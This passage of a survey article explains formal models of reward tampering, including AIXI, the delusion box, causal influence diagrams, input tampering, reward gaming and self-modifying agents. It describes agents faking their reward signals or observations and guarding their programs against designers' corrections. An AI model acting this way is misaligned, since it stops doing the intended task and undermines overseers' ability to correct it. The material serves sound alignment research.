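# Formal models of reward tampering: how wireheading depends on agent design

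## The claim that reward maximizers seize their reward, and the models used to test it

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent obtains more reward by interfering with the process that issues it, instead of by doing the task its designers intended. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which designers send an agent a number, called the reward, after each action and build the agent to maximize the total. Since 2011, researchers have used mathematical models to study which kinds of agent would have a reason to tamper. Their answers depend on design details that earlier, informal discussion had left vague.

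*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the designers' job in reinforcement learning into building an agent that is good at optimizing reward and building a reward process that supplies suitable rewards. The reward process usually centers on an implemented reward function, a program or device that turns information about the world into a number. The number that reaches the agent is its observed reward. The designers care about the intended reward, which would track the task itself. Textbook treatments assume that the two rewards are the same. Tampering becomes possible when the agent's own actions can make them differ.

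### The argument and its history

The informal argument is older than any of the formal work and takes only a few lines:

1. The agent maximizes reward.
2. Reward is a physical signal, which some device or program in the world produces.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can gain control of that signal.
4. Controlling the signal pays more reward than doing the task.
5. So a sufficiently capable agent will take control of the signal.

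Premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute in principle. An implemented reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, and programs have vulnerabilities. Everitt and colleagues point out that in some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves makes the machine execute arbitrary code, so a capable enough player could set its score directly. Designers can isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defenses to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

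Premise 4 is a comparison, and it fails if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation, because the agent then has nothing to gain by tampering with it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 conference paper, includes the reverse of premise 4 among its conditions for an agent that people can steer: solving the task must lead to higher reward than the agent could get otherwise. A designer who relies on reward needs that condition to hold, which becomes less likely as the range of things the agent can do widens.

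The image behind the argument comes from a 1954 neuroscience experiment, in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward center of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pressing a bar. The rats kept pressing, neglecting food and sleep. The analogy with a machine is loose, because the experimenters had installed the wire and the bar, and the rat only had to discover what the bar did. The argument above concerns an agent that has never tampered with its reward signal and works out in advance that doing so would increase its reward.

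Much of the early discussion concerned AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical definition of optimal intelligence. When Hutter brought it to a mailing list two years later, Wei Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, pointed out that AIXI's real objectives lie outside the agent, in the part of the environment that gives it reward. He argued that unless this evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weak points in it and collect reward without accomplishing anything, and he gave drug abuse as an example. He added that assuming a sufficiently intelligent evaluator only moves the problem elsewhere. He suggested putting the evaluation inside the agent and basing it on the state of the world, including things the agent will never observe, such as what happens after its death. Researchers returned to this idea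 in formal work a decade later.

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter wrote that agents more intelligent than their human teachers might manipulate or threaten them to get reward, and that where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought it would probably resist, because hacking would be unlikely to improve its long-term survival, and compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. But an agent that could seize its reward signal and also secure its power supply would not damage its prospects the way drug users damage theirs. Survival also matters to AIXI only insofar as it brings more reward.

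Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had been criticizing AIXI on mailing lists since 2003, concluded that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem" and was relying on specific examples. That was a fair complaint about the argument as it stood, but Hibbard later conceded the substance. He had proposed building powerful AI that would value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he conceded that such a system would do best by modifying people so that they became easier to satisfy, and he called this one instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, citing Hutter's book.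 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the worry about wireheading, the older and looser name for an agent's seizing its own reward signal, to a much wider readership.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued the opposite in 2008, that capable agents will protect their goals. An agent that plans ahead can foresee that changing its reward function would change its later behavior, and that this behavior would score worse by its current function. So it has a reason to keep the function as it is.

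The informal argument and Omohundro's argument cannot both be right about the same agent. Suppose the agent finds a switch that replaces its implemented reward function with a program that always outputs the largest possible number. The informal argument implies that the agent flips the switch, since its observed reward then stays at the maximum forever. Omohundro's argument implies that it leaves the switch alone and perhaps guards it, since an agent with the new program would have no reason to keep producing whatever the old program rates highly. Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the literature in 2013 and concluded that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving optimizers remained unsolved, "despite opinion of many that such machines will choose not to wirehead".

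The conflict comes from an ambiguity in premise 1. "Maximizes reward" can mean that the agent makes the numbers it receives as large as possible, whatever program produces them at the time. Such an agent would favor the switch. The phrase can also mean current-reward evaluation, in which the agent uses its present reward function to evaluate possible futures and picks the one that scores highest. An agent that works this way would avoid the switch.

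Both sides often use the drug comparison, which hides this difference. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains that he does not take up methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now. Hutter's abstainer declines the drug because its later harms are too great. That reason would not apply to a drug with no side effects, whereas Hibbard's would still apply if the drug made him stop caring about his wife.

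None of this makes Omohundro's agent safe. If its designers gave it a faulty reward function, the same reasoning gives it a motive to stop them from fixing the fault.

### Agents, decision processes and AIXI

Determining what an agent would do with the switch requires specifying exactly what it maximizes, and the models in this literature share a vocabulary for doing so. At each time step, the agent performs an action and then receives a reward and an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver. The history is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every possible history. In this literature, saying that an agent "wants" something means only that the policy which maximizes its objective tends to bring that thing about.

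Rewards arrive at different times, and many models discount the later ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes the expected value of

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A low $\gamma$ makes the agent short-sighted. Other models use no discount and simply stop the sum after a fixed number of steps.

Discounting bears directly on premise 4, as a small calculation shows. Let the task pay a reward of 1 at every step forever. Let tampering pay nothing during $n$ steps of preparation and $M$ at every step after that. The task is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and tampering is worth $\gamma^n M/(1-\gamma)$, so tampering pays better exactly when

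$$\gamma^n M > 1.$$

If tampering takes 20 steps of preparation and then yields ten times the reward, an agent does better by tampering when $\gamma^{20} \times 10$ is greater than 1. This product is about 1.2 for an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, which does better by tampering, and about 0.39 for an agent with $\gamma = 0.85$, which does better by working. Far-sightedness can keep an agent from seeking a quick reward that would ruin it later, as Hutter argued, but it can also make a slow, well-prepared takeover of the reward signal worthwhile.

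The most common model of the world in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state can be the positions of dirt and furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the state of the entire universe for an agent acting in the wider world. The agent sees the full state in the basic version, but in the partially observable version it gets only an observation and has to infer the rest.

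In a standard Markov decision process, the reward function assigns a number to each state. It is part of the problem's definition, not part of the world the process describes, so no action can change it, just as no chess move can change the rules about checkmate. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues note, one cannot determine within such a process whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. The modeler first has to turn the reward function into a variable that can change over time and declare which part of the environment counts as that variable. That declaration is an interpretation, so two modelers could look at the same physical events and disagree about whether tampering had taken place.

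AIXI drops the assumption that anyone knows the transition probabilities. The agent considers every computable environment at once and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it up through several stages, but the result fits on one line:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m \,\right]$$

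Here $\pi$ is a policy, and $\arg\max_\pi$ picks the policy that maximizes the expression to its right. $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of all computable environments, and $\nu$ is one of them. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$, so the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ halves with every additional bit. $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the average outcome if the agent follows policy $\pi$ and $\nu$ is the true environment. The brackets contain the sum of the rewards from the first step to step $m$, when the agent's lifetime ends. The formula has no separate term for learning because a policy responds to the history, and as the history grows, the environments that fit it poorly stop mattering.

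No computer can run AIXI, since $K$ is uncomputable, but it is useful here as a limiting case. Someone who doubts premise 3 can object that a given machine is not clever enough to get at its reward. Using AIXI rules out that objection, though not objections unrelated to cleverness. Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Later results weakened this claim, because such rankings depend on which universal machine measures the length of programs, but the tampering argument does not depend on Hutter's claim.

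The bracket at the end of the formula adds up rewards regardless of their source, so a reward that the agent sends itself from a captured transmitter counts the same as one from a satisfied user. In many of the environments in $\mathcal{M}$, some sequence of actions leads to a permanent stream of maximal reward, and an agent that comes to believe it is in one of them will follow that sequence. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this observation in 2011 with the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

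In Hutter's formal picture of AIXI, the agent and environment are two computers that exchange actions and perceptions along shared tapes, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* calls this a Cartesian barrier, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. A physical agent has no such protection, because its memory and program are part of the world it acts on. AIXI is therefore useful for studying whether an agent would take control of its incoming signal, but of little help in studying an agent that might rewrite itself.

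### Causal influence diagrams

Even in a model that does represent the reward function as part of the world, the equations can make it hard to see where a motive to tamper comes from. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams for this purpose. They combine the causal graphs of statistics with the influence diagrams of decision analysis. Each node stands for a variable, arrows connect the nodes, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. There are three kinds of node:

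- a square decision node, where the agent chooses an action;
- a round chance node, for anything else that happens in the world;
- a diamond utility node, for a quantity the agent maximizes, such as its reward at one step.

A solid arrow from one variable to a chance or utility node means that the variable can affect that node. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it makes that decision. Its policy can use only this information. The diagram comes with probabilities for each chance and utility node given the nodes that point to it. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected sum over the utility nodes.

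The diagrams help to locate instrumental goals, the things an agent would bring about as a means to something else. In this framework, an event is an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it in turn raises what the agent maximizes. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, so influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility, that is, on a chain of arrows that all point forward. A diagram can prove that a motive is absent but not that one is present, because the probabilities behind it may make an effect zero or give it the wrong sign.

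The diagram $A \to X \to U$ illustrates both rules. At node $A$, a cleaning robot decides whether to cover its own camera. Node $X$ is the picture the camera takes. The utility node $U$ is the robot's reward, which a program computes from the picture, giving 1 if the floor looks clean and 0 if it does not. The picture lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so influencing it may be an instrumental goal.

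If the designers make the reward depend on the weight of dust in the bag instead of the picture, the robot's decision can still affect both the picture and the reward. The arrows are then $A \to X$ and $A \to U$, with none from $X$ to $U$, so influencing the picture cannot be an instrumental goal, whatever the probabilities are and however intelligent the robot is. Alternatively, the designers could keep the reward dependent on the picture but mount the camera on the ceiling, where nothing the robot does can affect what it shows. This removes the arrow from $A$ to $X$, so the robot again has no motive to influence the picture.

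Adding numbers to the earlier diagram, $A \to X \to U$, illustrates the other rule. Suppose the program always reads the picture from a covered lens as a clean floor, but reads the picture from an uncovered lens that way only 70 percent of the time. Covering the lens brings an expected reward of 1 and leaving it uncovered brings 0.7, so the agent has a motive to cover it. If a programmer then changes one line so that a blank picture counts as dirty, covering the lens brings 0 and the motive disappears, even though the diagram stays the same.

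If every path from a variable to a utility runs through a learning agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a robot might wipe its lens to see and steer better. Such a motive is often welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it can go wrong, for instance when an agent forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences.

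A proof that an agent has no motive to tamper relies on arrows missing from the diagram, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. If the robot could climb up to the camera on the ceiling, the guarantee would no longer hold. But if the arrows are truly absent, the guarantee holds however capable the agent is, because greater intelligence gives it no more reason to tamper.

### Three ways to collect reward without doing the task

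Informal discussion tends to conflate several failures that have different remedies. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) listed wireheading, delusion boxes and misspecified reward functions as separate ways a reinforcement learner can go wrong. A self-driving car rewarded for reaching its destination can illustrate all three.

In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that updates it. For example, if the car receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, it could work out how to write its own update and install a reward program that gives the maximum reward wherever the car is.

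In input tampering, the agent feeds its reward program false information without changing the program. Everitt and colleagues imagine a car discovering a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination without going there. The car then stops driving, and its reward program runs as written on a false position.

An agent can game a flawed reward function without interfering with anything. Suppose a programmer writes code that rewards a car for every arrival, forgetting that it can arrive more than once. The car then shuttles back and forth across the edge of the destination zone and gets a reward each time. The program is unaltered and receives accurate information, but its original code was flawed.

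Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" to cover the forged update and the GPS trick but not the shuttling car. They describe input tampering as a specific variety of gaming, since in both cases an unaltered reward function rewards the wrong thing. In input tampering, though, the agent has changed the relation between the world and the reward function's input, beyond the range the designers meant to allow. Everitt and colleagues apply "wireheading" to interference with the reward program or its output, while Hibbard also counts the delusion box, where the agent falsifies what it observes.

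The difference matters to designers because a better reward function fixes gaming, at least in principle, but does not by itself prevent reward-function tampering. Even a perfect reward function cannot penalize an agent that has replaced it. An agent with no motive to tamper, meanwhile, will still maximize a badly written reward function.

The argument circulated on mailing lists and later on web forums for about a decade before Ring and Orseau, and separately Daniel Dewey, presented formal treatments at the 2011 conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a small meeting about machines with broad, human-like competence. Hibbard replied in that community's journal in 2012, and Everitt and colleagues published their causal-diagram analysis in 2021 in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal.

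## The delusion box: agents that score their own observations

Hutter's formal model assumes that whatever the environment sends reaches the agent unaltered. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, dropped this assumption. They gave four idealized agents complete control over their own inputs and concluded that three of the four would use it to score well without doing what their designers intended.

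### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, and the delusion box sits between that world and the agent. A single time step runs as follows:

1. The agent issues an action with two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The first part, $d_t$, is a program for the box. The second, $a^e_t$, is an ordinary action in the world.
2. The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ with an observation $o^e_t$. It cannot read $d_t$.
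3. The box runs the program on that observation.
4. The agent receives the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$, and never sees the original unless its program passes it on.

At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts. The box stands for any way a real agent could control what reaches its sensors. For example, a robot could hold a photograph in front of its own camera.

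All four agents follow one template. The agent considers every program that might be its environment, and $\rho$ gives the prior weight of each. After a history $h$, it keeps only the programs that would have produced those observations in response to its actions, and $\rho(h)$ is their combined prior weight. A utility function $u$ assigns a score to each history. A horizon function $w(t,k)$ says how much the score at step $k$ counts for an agent deciding at step $t$. The value of an action $a$ after history $h$ is then

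$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao), \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha),$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the history. The left-hand equation averages over the observations that might follow the action. The right-hand one adds the score at the present step to the value of the best action available next. The agent takes the action with the highest value. AIXI is the case in which shorter programs get more weight and $u$ is the reward.

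The agents differ only in what they score and when:

| Agent | Score $u(h)$ | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | all steps, with the weight halving each time |
| Predictor | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
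| Knowledge seeker | $-\rho(h)$, which rises as the agent rules out environments | only the step $m$ steps ahead |

### How sure the reward learner has to be

The reward learner receives its reward as part of its observation. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

Let $p$ be the agent's credence that its environment contains a box, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, because it pays 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. Working honestly is worth at most $pr + (1-p)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the full reward of 1. So the agent uses the box no later than when

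$$p > pr + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is 0.50 when honest work yields no reward, 0.67 when it yields 0.5 and 0.91 when it yields 0.9. An agent that gets more reward from honest work must be more confident in the box because it has more to lose if it is wrong. But the threshold stays below 1 for every $r$ below 1, so raising the reward for honest work only delays the switch, provided the agent's credence keeps rising.

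These figures are upper limits. If honest work also yielded a reward of only $r$ in a world without a box, the agent would switch as soon as $p$ exceeded $r$. At $r = 0.5$, the threshold would be a credence of 0.50 instead of 0.67. An agent that got no reward from honest work would try the box if it assigned any probability above zero to the box existing.

The argument depends on the agent becoming confident that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for $p$ to be sufficiently high. This is a substantial assumption because AIXI can settle into suboptimal behavior in some environments, as Orseau (2011) notes in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. A reward learner that settles early into a routine with high reward may never collect the evidence it would need to choose the box.

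Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. The inequality for the reward learner follows from its assumptions in two lines. The arguments about the other agents are looser. Several of them concern an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau expect, but do not show, that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

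### The goal seeker and the predictor

The goal seeker's utility function is part of the agent and checks whether the observations so far satisfy some condition, so there is no reward channel to capture. The agent can still program the delusion box to produce observations that satisfy that condition.

Suppose the shortest run of observations that meets the condition takes 3 steps, while meeting it by acting in the world takes 10. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so forging the observations is worth at least $p \times 2^{-3}$ and honest work is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1 percent. In general the threshold is $2^{\ell^{+}-\ell}$, where $\ell^{+}$ is the length of the forged run and $\ell$ the length of the honest one. The longer the task takes, the less evidence of a box the agent needs to abandon it.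 If delay didn't reduce the value of success, the box would attract the agent only by making success more likely.

The predictor scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. By a standard result, a good predictor makes roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$. With logarithms to base 2, it makes about 1,000 mistakes learning a complicated world with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$. Learning only that the environment contains a delusion box takes fewer mistakes, because all the environments with a box together have more prior weight than any one of them. If their combined weight is $2^{-20}$, the agent makes only about 20 mistakes before it concludes that it is in one of them. It can then program the box to show the same picture forever and predict it perfectly.

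Unlike the goal seeker and the predictor, which have to replace what they see, the reward learner falsifies only its reward and can still watch the world through the rest of its observation. Ring and Orseau compare its behavior to drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

The agents also differ in what they falsify. Everitt and colleagues class the delusion box as input tampering, and picture an AI building the box around both itself and its implemented reward function. The goal seeker fits that description because its function runs unaltered on false information. In Ring and Orseau's version of the reward learner, the box overwrites the reward after the environment has issued it. Protecting only the information that goes into the reward function would therefore stop the tampering Everitt and colleagues describe, but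 not this overwriting.

### Why the knowledge seeker looks at the world

The knowledge seeker scores well when its observations rule out environments that it had considered possible. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely environments, four of which contain a box. By programming the box once and seeing the result, it can rule out the four without a box, which leaves half of the prior weight. Further output from the box rules out nothing more, because the box produces what the agent programmed in all four remaining environments. Observing the inner environment can rule out three of these and leave one eighth of the prior weight. The agent's score is $-\rho(h)$, the negative of the remaining weight, so it gets $-1/2$ at best by staying in the box but can get $-1/8$ by observing the inner environment.

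Ring and Orseau state this result for the optimal knowledge seeker, which already knows the true environment when it plans but still scores itself by $\rho$. They claim that it will not use the box consistently, which does not rule out an occasional test.

Orseau later explained the intuition in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He thought knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

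Orseau also described a flaw in the 2011 agent, which works only in deterministic environments, where the same program and the same actions always give the same observations. If the world contains real randomness, the agent may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he conceded could well be called self-delusion. The argument about the box has the same gap, because it assumes the agent knows what the box's program will output. A box with access to a random source could keep surprising the agent indefinitely.

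Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the flaw by changing what counts as knowledge. Their agent values observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in, whereas the older design valued observations it had considered improbable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the older design entropy-seeking and the newer one information-seeking.

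Suppose every environment the agent considers possible contains a screen that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at random. Each look at the screen yields eight bits of surprise. It yields no information, because the pattern is equally likely under every hypothesis and so doesn't change the agent's beliefs about which one is true. Opening a door that distinguishes two equally likely environments yields one bit of surprise and one bit of information. The entropy seeker therefore watches the screen, while the information seeker opens the door. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, reports this behavior in a small grid world with a noisy tile next to the starting square. Two kinds of entropy seeker stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the information seeker ignored it.

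Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Orseau counts it as an advantage that the agent needs no teacher, but this also leaves no obvious way to assign it a task, which makes it a strange choice for a system meant to get something done. Nothing in its utility function favors curing a disease over dissecting the patient to study it. Hibbard objected that this utility function is too specialized, since designers want to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many different purposes.

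### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agents have been immortal, and an immortal agent risks nothing by staying in the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the inner environment, where the world can read and change it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world executes whatever program is there. Each action now has a third part, the program the agent proposes to run next, and each observation includes the program the environment actually returns.

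For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 for each step in which its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. This agent can become very timid. They imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent gives this environment enough weight, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

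They then argue that a reward learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The argument covers a special case with these conditions:

- The agent's program can only be the original or one particular replacement, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, sets its own reward to 0 and proposes itself as the next program.
- The observation has enough room, apart from the reward, to carry everything the inner environment sends. The agent can then fake its reward and still see the world, including the reward it would otherwise have received.
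- The agent already knows the true environment.

The optimal agent sets its reward to 1 at every step while its original program is running, and the reward is 0 while the simpleton is running. The survival agent also scores 1 exactly when its original program is in place, apart from a shift of one time step that Ring and Orseau ignore. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

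This result does not depend on what the original reward was for. A reward learner built to play chess and another built to clean floors would both fake their reward and use their remaining actions to keep their programs intact. Unlike the rats in Olds and Milner's experiment, such an agent would attend carefully to anything that threatened it, including designers who tried to correct the problem by editing its program.

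How far the result extends beyond the special case depends on the conditions. The first matters because if the replacement program also set the reward to 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced, so it would have no reason to resist. The second matters because an agent that could not see the world would have trouble defending itself. For the third, Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume, but do not prove, that a learning agent would behave similarly and become identical in the limit.

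The agents that blind themselves face a harder choice. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to reach a state where it could safely use the box for long enough. If pursuing the goal in the world were dangerous, it might use the box at once. The predictor would have to watch for danger to live longer, but watching would lead to prediction errors. The knowledge seeker also has to preserve its program to keep learning, but it does not reduce to a survival agent, because an intact program does not guarantee that the next observation will be informative.

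Whether an agent tries to survive also depends on the reward it assigns to its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this in AIXI-style agents without a delusion box. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimated probability of dying, meaning that it will receive no further observations and take no further actions. AIXI's formula implicitly gives death a reward of 0. They proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

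*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. The risky action gives 2, but has a one-half chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. If a reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to $-2$ and $-1/3$, so the agent prefers the action that will probably kill it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

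Ring and Orseau's simpleton does not die in this sense, since it still receives rewards, though they are 0 where the original agent would have received 1. But suppose a reward learner's rewards ranged from $-1$ to 0, and it received nothing further after losing its program. The box could then offer at most a permanent reward of 0, which is also the value of death, so the agent would be indifferent between them. Wyeth and Hutter doubt the interpretation of the missing probability as a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with an actual chance of death, and they suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next.

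### What the result depends on

Ring and Orseau's four agents have the same planning method, the same kind of prior and access to the same delusion box. They differ only in their utility and horizon functions. One of them stays out of the box, and this difference in behavior must come from what the agents score.

Dewey (2011) made a related argument in *Learning What to Value*. He argued that whatever designers hope to convey through rewards, a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximize expected reward. Since this is not a human goal, such agents will often work at cross-purposes to people. He proposed agents that start without knowing their utility function and learn it from whatever their designers specify as evidence. Hibbard traced the trouble with reinforcement learners in both papers to utility functions defined on the agent's observations. The problem is not limited to agents that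 maximize reward. The goal seeker has its own utility function but still uses the delusion box, because that function depends only on observations.

Suppose an agent's score depends only on the string of observations it receives. A delusion box lets the agent obtain any string, including those the world would never produce in response to its actions. The best score among all strings is at least as high as the best score among those the world can produce, and it is higher whenever the world cannot produce a highest-scoring string. The state of the world then matters to the agent only if it affects the agent's ability to keep using the box.

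Intelligence affects only how soon an agent finds the box and becomes sure that it works, not which string scores best. Hibbard points out that the arguments hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, would not keep an agent from using the box. Its proofs measure improvement by the same utility function, so a proof that the box yields more utility would count as a proof that using it is an improvement.

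The predictor's score depends on its actions as well as its observations, because it predicts what will follow from what it has just done, yet it still uses the delusion box. A score based on observations alone is enough to create the problem, but other scores can create it too. The problem arises when input that the agent wrote for itself can score as well as input from the world. The predictor scores higher on input it wrote, because that input is the easiest to predict, while the knowledge seeker gains nothing from such input once it knows how the box works.

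This suggests making the score depend on where an observation came from. The agent's history contains its actions, including every program it sends to the box, so a utility function could in principle assign 0 to any history in which the agent falsified its inputs. The 2011 template allowed for such functions, though Wyeth and Hutter say it only hinted at the general theory. They develop the missing mathematics and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function on histories. Roughly, a function is continuous if the early part of a history determines its value to within a small margin. Writing a function that penalizes falsified inputs is harder, because the designers would have to recognize a delusion box in every physical form it might take, from a forged GPS signal to a photograph in front of a lens. Hibbard's answer was to have the agent infer a model of the world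 from its actions and observations together, and to apply the utility function to that model.

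## Self-modifying agents: which utility function judges the future

An agent whose utility function keeps it out of the delusion box could still end up using the box if it first replaced that function. Hibbard raised this possibility about his own proposal. Two earlier models of self-modifying agents are relevant to it.

The older was the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines* as a program with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs about the program itself. It starts with axioms about its hardware, environment, code and utility function. It switches to new code as soon as it has proved that switching now leads to higher utility than continuing to run the old code. Since the old code would have kept looking for improvements, the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. The machine can replace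 its utility function too, but only if it can prove that the change is an improvement according to the old function. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the highest reward comes from repeating one action forever as quickly as possible, such as stimulating a pleasure center. There, the machine may keep its goal but delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

In the other model, from a 2011 companion to the delusion box paper, Orseau and Ring let an agent choose its next program by expected value, without requiring a proof. Hibbard noted that they did not specify which program the agent picks when several tie for the highest value. In his version, the agent keeps its present policy unless another is strictly better. His Proposition 4 states that such an agent never changes its policy if its discount factor is constant and the environment can neither read nor write its program.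 The proof is by contradiction. If another policy had a strictly higher value, it would also have a strictly higher value after at least one possible next observation, so it would make a better choice there than the original policy. But by definition the original policy makes the best available choice after every history.

### Actions that choose the agent's successor

Hibbard's agent and Orseau and Ring's agent both evaluate a rewrite by their present utility function and take into account how they would behave afterwards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens to agents that do only one of these things, or neither.

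Their model splits each action into two parts. The first part, $\check{a}_t$, is an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move. In one version of the model, the second part specifies the agent's next policy, so that $a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$. In the other, it specifies the next utility function, so that $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. An agent that does not modify itself selects the policy or utility function it already has. The original policy $\pi_1$ therefore determines only the first action. That action selects the policy that determines the second action, and so on.

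The agent can select only policies that have names. Each action contains a policy, and a policy is itself a rule for choosing actions, so there are always more policies than names. Computer programs are a natural choice of names. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy, so this restriction does not force the agent into a bad choice.

Many physical events count as a change of policy in this model. A humanoid robot might plug itself into a terminal and patch its own code, or a Mars rover might hit a rock and damage its computer. Ordinary learning does not count, because a learning program follows one fixed rule for turning its whole history into an action, even though it may respond differently to the same situation after more experience.

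The two versions of the model give the agent nearly the same power over its later behavior. For any policy the agent might want its successor to follow, some utility function makes that policy optimal, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. But a new utility function, unlike a new policy, can also change the score of future events if the agent uses the new function to score them.

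### Three ways to evaluate a rewrite

An agent that plans ahead in this model needs a utility function to score future steps and a prediction of who will be choosing its actions. For each of these it can use either what it has now or what it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by these settings:

- The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that point.
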